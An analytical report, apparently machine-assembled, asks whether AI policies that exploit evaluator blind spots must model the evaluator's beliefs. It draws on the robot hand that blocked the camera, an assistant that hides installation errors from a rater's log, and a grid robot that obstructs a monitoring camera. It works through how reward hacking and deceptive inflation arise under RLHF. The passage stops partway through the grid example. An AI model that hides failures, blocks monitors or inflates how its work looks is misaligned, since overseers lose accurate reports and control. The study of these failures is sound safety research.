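# Whether exploiting an evaluator's blind spots requires representing the evaluator's beliefs

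## The question and the distinctions it needs

Developers train many AI systems by having a person, or a program that stands in for a person, judge what the system does. Training makes behaviour that earned good marks more frequent. A judge who misses something may approve of behaviour that deserved a bad mark, and training then strengthens that behaviour as readily as it strengthens honest work. The question is whether a system must represent what the judge believes in order to exploit such a gap, or whether a learned link between certain situations and good marks is enough.

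In an invented example, a rater watches a cleaning robot through one camera above the living room door and grades each cleaning session. The robot picks up most crumbs but cannot get the last ones out of the carpet. In one session it happens to push these behind the sofa, out of the camera's view, and the rater sees a bare carpet and gives a good grade. After several hundred more sessions, the robot pushes crumbs behind the sofa every time. In the best-known real case, a robot hand seemed to grasp a ball because it blocked the camera's view. Whether an onlooker would be right to call such behavior deception depends on how the robot gets from its sensor readings to its movements.

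The *policy* is the trained system's rule for choosing actions from its inputs. The *evaluator* judges the policy's behaviour. A human evaluator is a *rater*, and an automated one is a *grader*. Graders include test scripts, language models that act as judges, and *reward models*, which are networks that developers train to predict raters' judgements. The policy then learns to raise the reward model's output. A *blind spot* is a kind of situation in which the evaluator approves of behaviour it would reject if it knew the facts.

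Most blind spots, unlike the carpet behind the sofa, have nothing to do with eyesight. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) notes that reward models can learn to reward text style or answer length only because these features correlate with what people prefer. A long, empty answer then earns a high score. Exploiting such a gap is usually called reward hacking, a term that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves for exploits aimed at a reward or measurement mechanism.

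It also matters which evaluator the policy has encountered. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, points out that a language model directly observes its training reward but not the judgement of the people who later read its answers. To mislead those people, an exploit that works on the reward has to work on their judgement too.

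### Four things a policy might contain

The route from crumbs to mark has several steps. Write *s* for the true state of the room at the end of a session, *v(s)* for what the camera shows, *b(v)* for what the rater takes to be true on seeing it, and *r(b)* for the mark that the rater gives to a room believed to be in that condition. Then

mark = *r*(*b*(*v*(*s*))).

When there are crumbs behind the sofa, *s* is a dirty room, *v* is a picture of bare carpet, *b* is the belief that the room is clean, and *r* returns a good mark. Every good mark the robot receives this way depends on the evaluator's false belief, but that doesn't imply that the policy has an internal counterpart for any of these steps.

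A *feature-to-approval map* is a learned link directly from observable features of a situation to approval, with no variable for what the evaluator sees or believes. The robot pushes when the sofa's back edge is ahead and there are crumbs at the brush, because pushing in that situation has led to good marks. The map approximates the whole composite function over the rooms that came up in training, but nothing in it represents the camera.

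Suppose instead that the policy computes which parts of the floor the camera covers, given the camera's position and the furniture in the way. The policy then has a *view model*, which represents what lies in the evaluator's line of sight in purely physical terms. The robot sends the crumbs behind the sofa because the camera doesn't cover that patch of floor, and any other uncovered patch would do as well. The policy contains a counterpart of *v* and a learned link from that counterpart to the mark.

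A *belief model* represents what the evaluator believes, which can differ from what is true. A robot with a belief model picks the sofa because crumbs there leave the rater thinking that the room is clean. Hiding the crumbs is one of several ways to produce that belief. A false entry in the robot's cleaning log might also produce it, with the crumbs left anywhere out of the camera's view.

The remaining candidate is a *model of what the evaluator rewards*, a counterpart of *r*. A policy with such a model represents the standard behind the mark, for instance that a session scores well if the final picture shows no crumbs, and does whatever meets that standard with the least effort. Here too, that means using the sofa. This model would be part of the policy, unlike a reward model, which is part of the training apparatus.

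Writers on reward hacking often don't distinguish between representing an evaluator's beliefs and representing what it rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "evaluator modeling" as a broad term for policies that track features of the oversight process, which could mean either. The difference is clear when the grader is a test script, because a policy can represent the script's conditions for passing in detail even though the script has no beliefs about whether a program works. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures something close to this in language models that write code. A judge scores each model's written reasoning from 0 to 5 on whether the model assesses its solution against the intended task, and separately on whether it predicts what the evaluator will accept or reject. A high score for prediction is evidence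 that the model represents what the grader rewards, but it leaves open whether the model represents anyone's beliefs.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Psychologists needed similar distinctions when they asked whether animals and young children understand other minds. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term *theory of mind* for the capacity to impute mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody observes these states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, and in 21 of 24 trials she chose the photograph that showed the solution. They recognised that she might have imputed a purpose to the man without imputing any knowledge, and they called this a theory of mind restricted to purpose. A policy that models what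 its evaluator rewards, and nothing else about the evaluator, is in roughly the same position.

Testing whether someone represents beliefs is harder, because an observer can usually predict other people's beliefs from the facts alone. The *false-belief task*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983, rules this out. In the version used in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look. Control questions check that the child knows where the marble is now and remembers where it was. To answer "the basket", the child has to keep Sally's belief separate from their own knowledge. Of 27 typically developing preschool children, 23 answered correctly on both trials. Of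 20 autistic children, 16 failed both, and all 16 pointed to where the marble really was.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with tasks in which a child says what somebody can see from another position. They argue that children can solve those tasks with spatial skill alone, and they cite earlier work in which autistic children did as well on them as their mental age would predict. The groups are small and the comparison is across separate studies, but it suggests that a person can have a view model without a belief model.

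The border between them is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014), a review of research on animals, describes Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's proposal for a "minimal" theory of mind. On their account, an agent *registers* an object at a place if it last encountered the object there, and it will act as if the object were still there. An animal that tracks registrations could predict where Sally will search without having the full adult concept of belief. But a registration can be out of date, so a policy that tracks registrations has a belief model by the definition above, though a minimal one.

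### Bennett on hiding from view

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the argument that bears most directly on the robot and its sofa when he was writing about monkeys and apes. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, had gathered 75 records of apparent deception, mostly from fellow primatologists. One concerns a female hamadryas baboon who spent 20 minutes shifting about two metres, still seated, to a place behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, which the group's leader often did not tolerate. From where the leader rested, he could see her tail, back and the crown of her head, but not her arms or the young male. Whiten and Byrne observed that a self-centred rule such as "move until I cannot see him" would not explain her posture, which fitted what *he* could see. They took this as evidence that she represented his state of mind.

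Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, a comment on their article, describes every such case in the same way: one animal, Agent, does something; another, Patience, responds in a way that suits Agent; and luck does not explain it. He then asks whether Agent acted intentionally, guided by some thought of the result, and if so, whether Agent intended only that Patience should behave in a certain way or meant to change her behaviour by changing her mental state. The only route from Agent's conduct to Patience's runs through her mind, but Bennett's question is about what Agent intended: "Was he relying on that route's being followed?"

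A simpler explanation could undermine a yes to either question. Agent may not be acting with intention, but only repeating a kind of movement that has worked before in similar physical circumstances. Bennett thinks evidence can count against this explanation if Agent brings about the same result through many different movements and in response to many different clues. But that shows only that Agent pursues the result. To credit him with thoughts about Patience's mind, we need reason to think he believes both that his action will put her in some mental state and that this state will make her respond as he wants. We lose that reason if he could have learned from experience that acts of one physical kind bring on responses of another, without thinking about her mental states.

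Hiding from view fails on this count. Bennett grants that complex manoeuvring like the baboon's is evidence of intention, but he denies that it is evidence of thoughts about a mind, because an animal could have a purely physical notion of line of sight, built from proximity and the absence of objects in between. A predator can keep downwind of its prey without thinking about what the prey smells, and the baboon may likewise keep a rock between itself and the leader without thinking about what the leader sees.

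In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober applies both readings to a later experiment, in which a subordinate chimpanzee takes food that a dominant one cannot see. The subordinate may act on the belief that an opaque barrier stands between the dominant animal and the food, or on the belief that the dominant animal did not see the food, and only the second belief is about a mental state.

Bennett seems right if hiding is the only evidence. The baboon's careful posture shows only that she was not following a rule centred on her own view. Bennett's argument shows that the observation gives little reason to suppose she had thoughts about the leader's mind, though she may have had them. Whiten and Byrne commended his "clear dissection" in their published reply and agreed that behavioural evidence would have to settle the matter.

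The argument applies to trained policies with little change. A drill corresponds to a feature-to-approval map, and a physical notion of line of sight is a view model. The mental state in Bennett's scheme could be a belief or a want, but a policy might model what its evaluator rewards without modeling anything the evaluator believes. His second question therefore has to be split in two to fit such a policy.

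### What counts as representing

All this depends on what it means for a policy to represent something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange et al., 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word and finds no single definition. In the loosest usage, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a heart rate represents excitement. Stricter usages require that the information be useful and in a usable format, or that the system actually use it.

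In this report, a policy represents something if it has an internal state that varies with that thing and uses that state to choose its actions. The second condition is necessary. A language model might carry a good deal of information about what its reader believes, since human conversation is full of it, and still exploit the reader's blind spots through a habit that never uses that information.

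Some philosophers also require that the state be capable of error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists misrepresentation as a third criterion beside information and use, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it on the ground that it adds nothing to a test of whether a state is a representation. That dispute matters less here than a difficulty Baker and colleagues observe, which is that a state that carries information about one thing usually carries information about others, and the correlation does not settle which of them it represents. While the robot trains, the camera's picture and the rater's belief change together, so a state that varies with one also varies with the other. The state counts as a belief model only if it follows the belief when the picture and the belief differ.

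### Why the difference matters

As long as the camera, the rater and the furniture stay the same, all four robots leave their crumbs behind the sofa and get the same marks, so the developer can't use the marks to tell them apart. Changing the evaluator can reveal how they differ, and experimenters build their tests on such changes.

If someone moves the camera to the opposite wall, a robot with a feature-to-approval map keeps pushing crumbs to the back of the sofa, now in full view, and the rater catches it. A robot with a view model pushes the crumbs to the other side, provided its inputs show where the camera has gone. If the camera stays in place but a visitor tells the rater about the crumbs, the picture does not change, so a robot with a view model has no reason to stop, but one with a belief model does. If the rater starts weighing the dustbin and ignoring the picture, and someone tells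 the robot, a policy that represents what the rater rewards has reason to fill the bin, perhaps with something other than crumbs.

How a robot exploits a blind spot matters to its developer because it affects what a repair achieves. Adding a second camera ends the habit of a robot that has only learned where pushing is rewarded. If the robot works out what the cameras cover, the second camera leaves it fewer hiding places but doesn't stop the hiding. If the robot models the rater's beliefs, even covering the whole floor may not be enough, because the rater also reads the cleaning log and the robot could use it to mislead them.

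## How the robot hand learned to block the camera

The cleaning robot has a real predecessor, a simulated robot that seemed to learn to grasp objects. The only first-hand account of it is a few sentences in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In it, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray present an algorithm they developed with DeepMind's safety team. The algorithm lets a person train a policy by comparing pairs of short videos, so nobody has to write a formula for the goal. In their main demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour.

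OpenAI's "Learning from Human Preferences" reports that its algorithm performs only as well as the rater's intuition about what looks correct, and that in some domains the policy ends up tricking the rater. For example, a robot that was supposed to grasp items instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers added thick white lines to the scene to make it easier for raters to estimate depth.

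The trick works because a picture from one camera doesn't record distance directly. An empty hand between the camera and the ball hides part of the ball, just as a hand gripping it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a paper on raters who see only part of a scene, cites this as a case where people misinterpreted the hand's movement. If the picture includes lines whose positions are known, a rater can use them to work out how far the hand is from the ball.

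Most people who retell the story describe it as deception. Google DeepMind (2020) wrote that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, introduces it as a case where a model may "deceptively shape" what a person sees. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as regularly leading others to believe something false, in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. The hand arguably meets that definition, since it regularly produced false beliefs and received good ratings because of them. But these descriptions concern the behaviour's effect on the rater, and they would fit equally well if the policy had no representation of the rater. What the policy could have represented depends on what information it received in training.

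### From the rater's screen to the policy's weights

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the algorithm in full. It trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The policy takes an observation of the simulated world and outputs an action. The reward model takes an observation and an action and outputs a number, the predicted reward for that moment. Three processes run at the same time. One lets the policy act and updates it, one collects comparisons from the rater, and one fits the reward model to those comparisons.

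The rater watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The contractors who did most of this work first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then typically spent three to five seconds on each pair. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw.

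The developers knew that the ratings depended on what was visible on the screen. They removed a penalty for large torques from the standard robotics tasks because raters cannot see torque. In a task where the robot balances a pendulum, they told raters that a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen was better than one they couldn't see.

Suppose a rater compares a clip of the grasping robot's empty hand in front of the ball with a clip of the hand waving off to one side. The rater believes the hand in the first clip is holding the ball and marks that clip as better. The database then gains one entry containing the two clips, stored as sequences of observations and actions, and a pair of weights (μ₁, μ₂). The weights are (1, 0) if the rater chose clip 1, (0, 1) if the rater chose clip 2, and (½, ½) for a tie. If the rater can't compare the clips, the algorithm stores nothing.

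The entry records which clip the rater chose but not why, so the rater's belief is lost at this step. A rater who knew the hand was empty but preferred clips with the hand in front of the ball would have produced the same entry.

**The reward model learns to predict the choices.** Write *R*₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the moments of clip 1, and *R*₂ for the same sum over clip 2. The algorithm turns these sums into a probability that the rater prefers clip 1:

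P(1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If *R*₁ is 2 and *R*₂ is 0, the probability is about 0.88, and if the sums are equal it is 0.5. It depends only on the difference between the sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates who will win. They also allow for careless raters by assuming that one response in ten is random, which in this example lowers 0.88 to about 0.84.

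Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred)],

where the sum runs over all the entries in the database. In the simple version of the formula, without the allowance for carelessness, a prediction of 0.88 adds about 0.13 to the loss if the rater did choose clip 1 and about 2.13 if the rater chose clip 2. Confident mistakes are costly, so the reward model moves towards whatever ranking the raters' choices imply.

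If raters cannot tell a clip of a real grasp from a clip of an empty hand in front of the ball, they will call such pairs ties or split their choices evenly. The loss on those pairs is then lowest when both clips have the same summed reward, so the reward model learns to score them alike, even if its inputs contain enough information to distinguish them.

The policy acts in the simulation, the reward model predicts a reward for each moment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that behaviour with high predicted reward becomes more frequent. For the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed spread, because the comparisons don't determine their absolute size.

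The rater therefore influences the policy only through a number, the predicted reward. The policy takes only observations as input, so it does not receive this number. The training algorithm uses it to set how strongly, and in which direction, to adjust the weights that produced an action. The rater's false belief that the hand is holding the ball affects the policy by giving hovering in front of the ball a higher predicted reward than waving.

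**The algorithm chooses new pairs to show.** Christiano and colleagues train several reward models on different samples of the database and average their outputs. To choose the next comparisons, the algorithm draws many candidate pairs, has each reward model predict which clip the rater would prefer, and sends the rater the pairs on which the predictions differ most. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues specify that the candidates come from the policy's latest behaviour, so the rater receives fresh clips.

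Fresh comparisons matter a great deal in this method. When the developers collected all the comparisons at the start, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. A rater who sees such a volley can mark it down, and the reward model changes. But the robot hand exploited an error the rater was making, so the rater approved new clips of the same trick too. The way the algorithm chose pairs probably made matters worse. Once the reward models all score a hand in front of the ball above a hand off to one side, the algorithm has little reason to show the rater that comparison again.

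The rater also gives feedback less often as training goes on. In the robotics experiments, the rate of new comparisons fell to half its initial value after two million frames.

### Why hovering beats grasping early in training

An example shows how such a loop can converge on the trick. The numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI published none for this robot. Suppose each attempt ends in a miss, an overlap or a grasp. In a miss, the hand is nowhere near the ball, either in reality or in the picture. In an overlap, the hand covers the ball in the picture without touching it. In a grasp, the hand holds the ball. Before the white lines are added, the reward model gives an approval of 0.05 to a miss, 0.85 to an overlap and 0.95 to a grasp. In 1,000 attempts, the untrained policy misses 899 times, overlaps 100 times and grasps once.

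Let each round of training change the frequency of a behaviour in proportion to

update = frequency × (approval − average approval).

A behaviour becomes more likely if it earns more reward than the policy's current average, and its probability rises faster if the policy already tries it often. This describes an idealised form of reinforcement learning with very small steps, which trust region policy optimisation roughly follows.

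The average approval at the start is 0.899 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.001 × 0.95, or about 0.131. The update for overlap is 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.131), or 0.0719, and the update for grasping is 0.001 × (0.95 − 0.131), or 0.00082. Training reinforces overlap about 88 times as strongly as grasping.

| | Miss | Overlap | Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early frequency | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Approval without depth cues | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
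| Update without depth cues | −0.0727 | +0.0719 | +0.0008 |
| Approval with depth cues | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Update with depth cues | −0.0053 | +0.0044 | +0.0009 |

The reward model gives a higher reward for grasping the ball than for overlapping it in the camera's view, and the policy learns overlap only because it is a hundred times as common. A hand moving at random sometimes passes in front of the ball, but grasping it takes a sequence of precise movements that a random policy almost never produces.

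The example even favours grasping, because it assumes that the reward model can already score a grasp. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robotics comparisons from an untrained policy. If there were 700 comparisons in total, the number their raters provided on the standard tasks, that quarter would be 175 pairs, or 350 clips. If one clip in a thousand shows a grasp and the clips are a random sample, there is a 70% chance that none of the 350 shows one. The reward model would then have to estimate the value of a grasp from clips of other behaviour.

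With depth cues added, raters can see that the hand is nowhere near the ball, and approval of overlap falls to 0.10. At the same early frequencies, average approval drops to 0.056. Overlap's update becomes 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.056), or 0.0044, and grasping's becomes 0.00089. Overlap still gains about five times as much as grasping because it remains slightly better than a miss and much more common than a grasp. The first few updates alone might therefore suggest that the repair had failed.

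The depth cues make a difference later. Suppose that misses have disappeared and the policy overlaps in 99 attempts out of 100 and grasps in the remaining one. The average approval is now close to that of overlap, so overlap has nothing more to gain. Grasping gains 0.00099 per round without the depth cues and 0.0084 with them, about eight and a half times as much. This is because learning to grasp would raise an overlapping policy's approval by only 0.10 if raters can't judge depth, compared with 0.85 if they can.

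If the same rule runs continuously from the early frequencies without the cues, overlap climbs to about 97% of attempts before grasping begins to displace it, and grasps become more common than overlaps only after 46 units of training time. With the cues in place from the start, overlap never exceeds 12%, and grasps overtake it after 5.4 units. A real run without cues might not recover, because a policy that hovers in nearly every attempt may stop trying to grasp, and in a neural network the updates that strengthen hovering can also weaken the movements a grasp needs. If raters could not tell hovering from grasping at all, both would earn the same approval and training would never favour grasping.

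The rater's belief appears in this calculation only as the number 0.85. The update rule would be the same if that number came from a grader with no beliefs, such as a script that awarded points whenever the hand's pixels covered the ball's.

### What the policy could have contained

A learned mapping from features of the scene to approval is enough to produce everything that OpenAI reported. If the policy received images from the rater's camera, the relevant feature was the hand overlapping the ball in the image. If it received coordinates instead, the feature was the hand's position relative to the ball along a fixed direction, which happened to point towards the camera. In both cases, moving the hand to that position had led to higher rewards, and the policy could learn this without representing the camera.

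The policy might still have had a view model, and have worked out where the camera's line of sight ran and put the hand across it. By Bennett's argument about line of sight, that would not be thinking about what the rater believed. There is also no sign that training favoured a view model. As far as anyone has reported, the camera never moved, so a policy that computed the line of sight would get no more reward than one that had just learned which direction to move the hand.

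A belief model is much less likely, because the robot hand's policy had no known source for one. The policy began by acting randomly and learned in a simulation that, on every published description, contained a robot and an object but no people. The rater was outside the simulation, watching clips that had already ended. A state that tracked the rater's beliefs would have had to arise from scratch, and it would have improved the score no more than a learned direction did. The numerical form of the rater's influence is not enough reason to doubt a belief model, since all rewards are numbers and can strengthen any internal structure that helps to raise them. If a policy already contains a model of what people believe, perhaps because it was trained on a great deal of human writing, reward could teach it to use that model on its rater.

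Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) classify the case similarly in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, as an example of ordinary reward hacking. They reserve the term "situationally-aware reward hacking" for policies that can reason about flaws in their feedback and exploit them only where they predict that nobody will notice. They say such a policy would need to know, among other things, how its human supervisors will respond to its behaviour and what they are looking for.

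That knowledge also covers the remaining candidate, a model of what the evaluator rewards, though the evidence here is harder to interpret. In OpenAI's videos of policies playing Atari games, a bar beside each frame shows what OpenAI calls the agent's prediction of how much a human evaluator would approve of its current behaviour. So the trained system as a whole contained an estimate of approval. But an estimate of how much a situation will please the rater isn't a representation of the standard the rater applies. The grasping robot had one task and, as far as is known, one unchanging standard, so nothing in its training required it to represent that standard separately from the situations that met it.

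### Whether the reward model represents the rater's belief

The reward model is a more plausible place to look for the rater's belief, since its only function is to predict what the rater will choose. Christiano and colleagues suggest viewing the predicted reward as a latent factor, a hidden quantity that explains the rater's judgements. In the notation used for the cleaning robot, where a mark is *r*(*b*(*v*(*s*))), the reward model approximates the entire chain from the state of the scene to the mark. Its output is a single number that already combines what the rater believes with what the rater wants.

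The network might still contain a unit that responds whenever a scene would convince the rater that the hand has the ball. Such a unit would respond both to a real grasp and to an empty hand in front of the ball, so it would match the rater's belief even when that belief was false. But a unit that represented "the rater will like this" would respond to the same scenes. As long as raters approve of a clip exactly when they believe it shows a grasp, fitting their comparisons does not push the network to represent belief and approval separately.

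Information from outside the clip can change the rater's belief without changing the reward model's score. Suppose a colleague tells the rater that the hand in these clips is always empty. The rater's belief changes at once, but the score stays the same because the reward model's only inputs, the observation and the action, have not changed. The score changes only after the rater has made new choices and training has fitted the network to them. A belief model must follow the rater's belief even when it differs from what the picture suggests, and by this criterion the reward model does not have one. It represents the usual effect of the rater's beliefs on the rater's choices.

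OpenAI's white lines did something close to this. They changed what raters believed about a given arrangement of hand and ball without changing the arrangement. If the networks received only coordinates, the lines weren't in their inputs and could affect the policy only through new comparisons and a refitted reward model. If the networks received images, the lines were visible to them, but the reward model could not have learned from the earlier comparisons that lines help people judge depth. On either assumption, a policy that had already learned to hover should have kept hovering for a while after the lines appeared, whereas one that understood how the lines helped the rater could have stopped immediately. OpenAI does not report which happened, or whether the developers restarted training after adding the lines.

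### Gaps in the record

The robot hand does not appear in the paper that describes the algorithm, or in its conference version. Christiano and colleagues report on eight simulated robotics tasks, seven Atari games and three new behaviours: a backflip, a two-legged robot running on one leg, and a car that keeps level with the traffic. The task closest to grasping has an arm move its tip towards a red dot. The account above of how the hand's training worked therefore assumes that the developers used the published algorithm without important changes. This is reasonable, because OpenAI presents the hand as a result of the same system, but the details could differ.

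OpenAI does not specify whether the grasping robot's policy and reward model received numerical features or images. In the published robotics tasks, both networks worked from numerical features such as positions and velocities, while the rater watched a video. In the Atari games, both networks received the same screen images. The grasping robot's inputs would affect what kind of feature the policy could have learned and whether the reward model had the information to distinguish a grasp from an overlap.

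Whether the repair worked is also uncertain. The developers write that they "addressed" the problem, but they don't report how often the robot grasped the object before or after the change. They use a single animation to illustrate both the trick and the lines meant to stop it.

Later writers have not filled these gaps. Dharna and colleagues collected new first-hand accounts for 16 of their 26 anecdotes, but for this one they cite only the blog post. Nobody has published an examination of the policy's internal states or a test in which the camera moved or the rater learned the truth from someone else.

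The claim that the policy had no belief model is therefore an inference from how it was trained. The inference is strong because a belief model would have had to develop without any known source and without increasing the policy's reward. The same reasoning is weaker against a view model. A robot has to learn geometry to reach for things, and a policy that represents where its hand is relative to a ball already has much of what it needs to represent a line of sight.

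## Why optimisation can find a blind spot that the policy does not represent

We can only infer that the robot hand has no model of the evaluator's beliefs. In a small enough mathematical example, however, the whole policy fits into one sentence, so anyone can check what it contains. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and their co-authors, works through such an example as part of a general account of training on the judgement of a rater who sees only some of what happens.

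### The return as the rater perceives it

Call one run of a policy a session, and write *s* for the full sequence of states in it. Each state has a reward, which measures how good it is by the rater's own standard, and the *return* *G*(*s*) is the sum of these rewards. The rater doesn't see *s*. They see *O*(*s*), a sequence of observations such as the lines of a log file, and they form a belief *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)), which gives a probability to each session *s*′ that might have taken place. The return as the rater perceives it is an average over those sessions, weighted by the belief:

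*G*ₒ(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′).

This is the same chain from the living room to the mark, with *O* replacing the camera's picture and *B* the rater's belief. The belief can now be uncertain, so a rater who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden mess takes off half the points.

The rater compares pairs of sessions by the same logistic formula as in the robot hand's algorithm, but applied to perceived returns. The reward-learning algorithm assumes that the rater saw everything. If a given state always produces the same observation, the algorithm recovers *G*ₒ from unlimited comparisons, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. The policy therefore learns to maximise its average perceived return, *J*ₒ, although the developers wanted a high average true return, *J*.

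Lang and colleagues split the gap between the two into two kinds of error. A session's overestimation error is the amount by which its perceived return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. With *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for the averages of these errors over a policy's sessions,

*J*ₒ − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher *E*⁺ and a higher *J*ₒ, and *overjustification* if it has a lower *E*⁻ and a lower *J*. An overjustifying policy reduces the rater's unfair doubts but does the task worse. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons gives the example of a child who is cleaning the house and keeps walking through the living room with the broom so that his parents can see him working. The cleaning takes longer, and he gets in the way of the television.

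The main theorem compares a policy that is best by *J* but not by *J*ₒ with one that is best by *J*ₒ but not by *J*. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first. Going from the first policy to the second raises *J*ₒ and lowers *J*, so *J*ₒ − *J* goes up, and *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ goes up with it. This means that *E*⁺ has risen, *E*⁻ has fallen, or both. A rise in *E*⁺ together with the rise in *J*ₒ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in *E*⁻ together with the fall in *J* is overjustification. The proof does not depend on how either policy computes its actions.

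### An assistant that hides error messages

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. A successful installation earns another 10 points and a failed one loses 5. The assistant can also add a short instruction to the installation command to discard any error message. If the installation then fails, the rater would count the concealment as a further loss of *r* points.

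A success appears in the log either way. A hidden failure leaves a log that mentions only the drivers, and so does an assistant that stopped after the drivers. Let *h* be the probability that the rater, on reading such a log, gives to a hidden failure. The perceived return is then 1 − *h*(5 + *r*), whatever really happened. With *r* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, this is −2, compared with −4 for a failure that shows up in the log. Under the simplest form of the logistic formula, the rater prefers the hidden failure about 88% of the time. A rater who knew the facts would value the hidden failure at −5 and would prefer the visible one about 73% of the time.

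The table gives the average returns of the three policies that matter, for two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested.

| | Stop after the drivers | Install CUDA, log errors | Install CUDA, hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return, chance of success 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Perceived return, suspicion 0.5 | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| True return, chance of success 0.1 | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Perceived return, suspicion 0.9 | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.86 |

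With an even chance of success, the assistant should install CUDA and log any errors, but hiding the errors has the highest perceived return. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average. With a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but a rater with a suspicion of 0.9 sees the lack of further output as a probable cover-up. This leads to overjustification, where training favours an installation with a 90% chance of failure because its log gives the rater nothing to suspect.

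When success and failure are equally likely, hiding has the higher perceived return as long as *h* is below 5/(5 + *r*), or about 0.83 here. A rater can therefore be 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure and still train the assistant to conceal failures, because the rater gives a silent log an expected value of −3.8, while a visible failure is worth −4 for certain. A rater trains the assistant to log errors instead if their suspicion is above the threshold, or if they know exactly how the assistant behaves and reason perfectly from that knowledge. The fully informed rater reads every silent log from the hiding assistant as a failure, so the perceived return of hiding drops to its true value of 3, below the 3.5 for logging.

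Lang and colleagues also simulated the example, including the rater. They fitted a reward model, a list with one number for each state, to the rater's choices between 28 pairs of sessions. They then used value iteration, a standard method that works out the best action in each state from the rewards of the states that can follow. The resulting policy installed the drivers and then installed CUDA with errors hidden. When they varied the penalty and the suspicion, the policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

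That policy is a table with an action for each state, and the entries that matter are "at the start, install the drivers" and "once the drivers are in, install CUDA and discard any errors". It has no entry for the log, the rater or the rater's suspicion. The suspicion affected the policy earlier, by changing the rewards used to compute it. Rewards that perfectly fit this rater's choices put a hidden failure 2 points above a logged one, while the true rewards put it 1 point below. Value iteration uses the rewards regardless of where they came from, so it would give the same result if someone had typed in the same numbers by mistake.

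The rater's belief affects which policy training produces. A rater with a suspicion of 0.9 would have produced a different list, and therefore a policy that logs its errors, so comparing the two policies could reveal something about the two raters. But neither policy has an internal state that varies with what its rater believes. If the first rater's suspicion rises to 0.9 after training, hiding becomes worth 3.3 to them and logging 3.5, but the policy still hides its errors.

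Lang and colleagues tested a possible remedy by giving the reward-learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs, so that it could allow for what the rater had not seen. This led to the truly best policy in three of four test cases, but in the fourth, with an even chance of success and a suspicion of 0.5, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have discarded an error, so the rater's choices couldn't determine separate rewards for the two, and the algorithm could settle on a reward that favoured hiding. The training apparatus contained a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, but the policy that hid the errors was still a table of states and actions.

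### A camera in a grid

The simulated rater has beliefs that a policy could have represented, but the evaluator in a toy model Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015 has none. A robot moves around a grid of five rows and seven columns containing six blocks, which it can push into a hole in the bottom corner. It earns a reward for each block that goes in, but the designer wants it to push in just one. A camera monitors the bottom row and ends the session once a block has gone into the hole. If another block in that row obstructs the camera, the session continues and the robot can collect more rewards.

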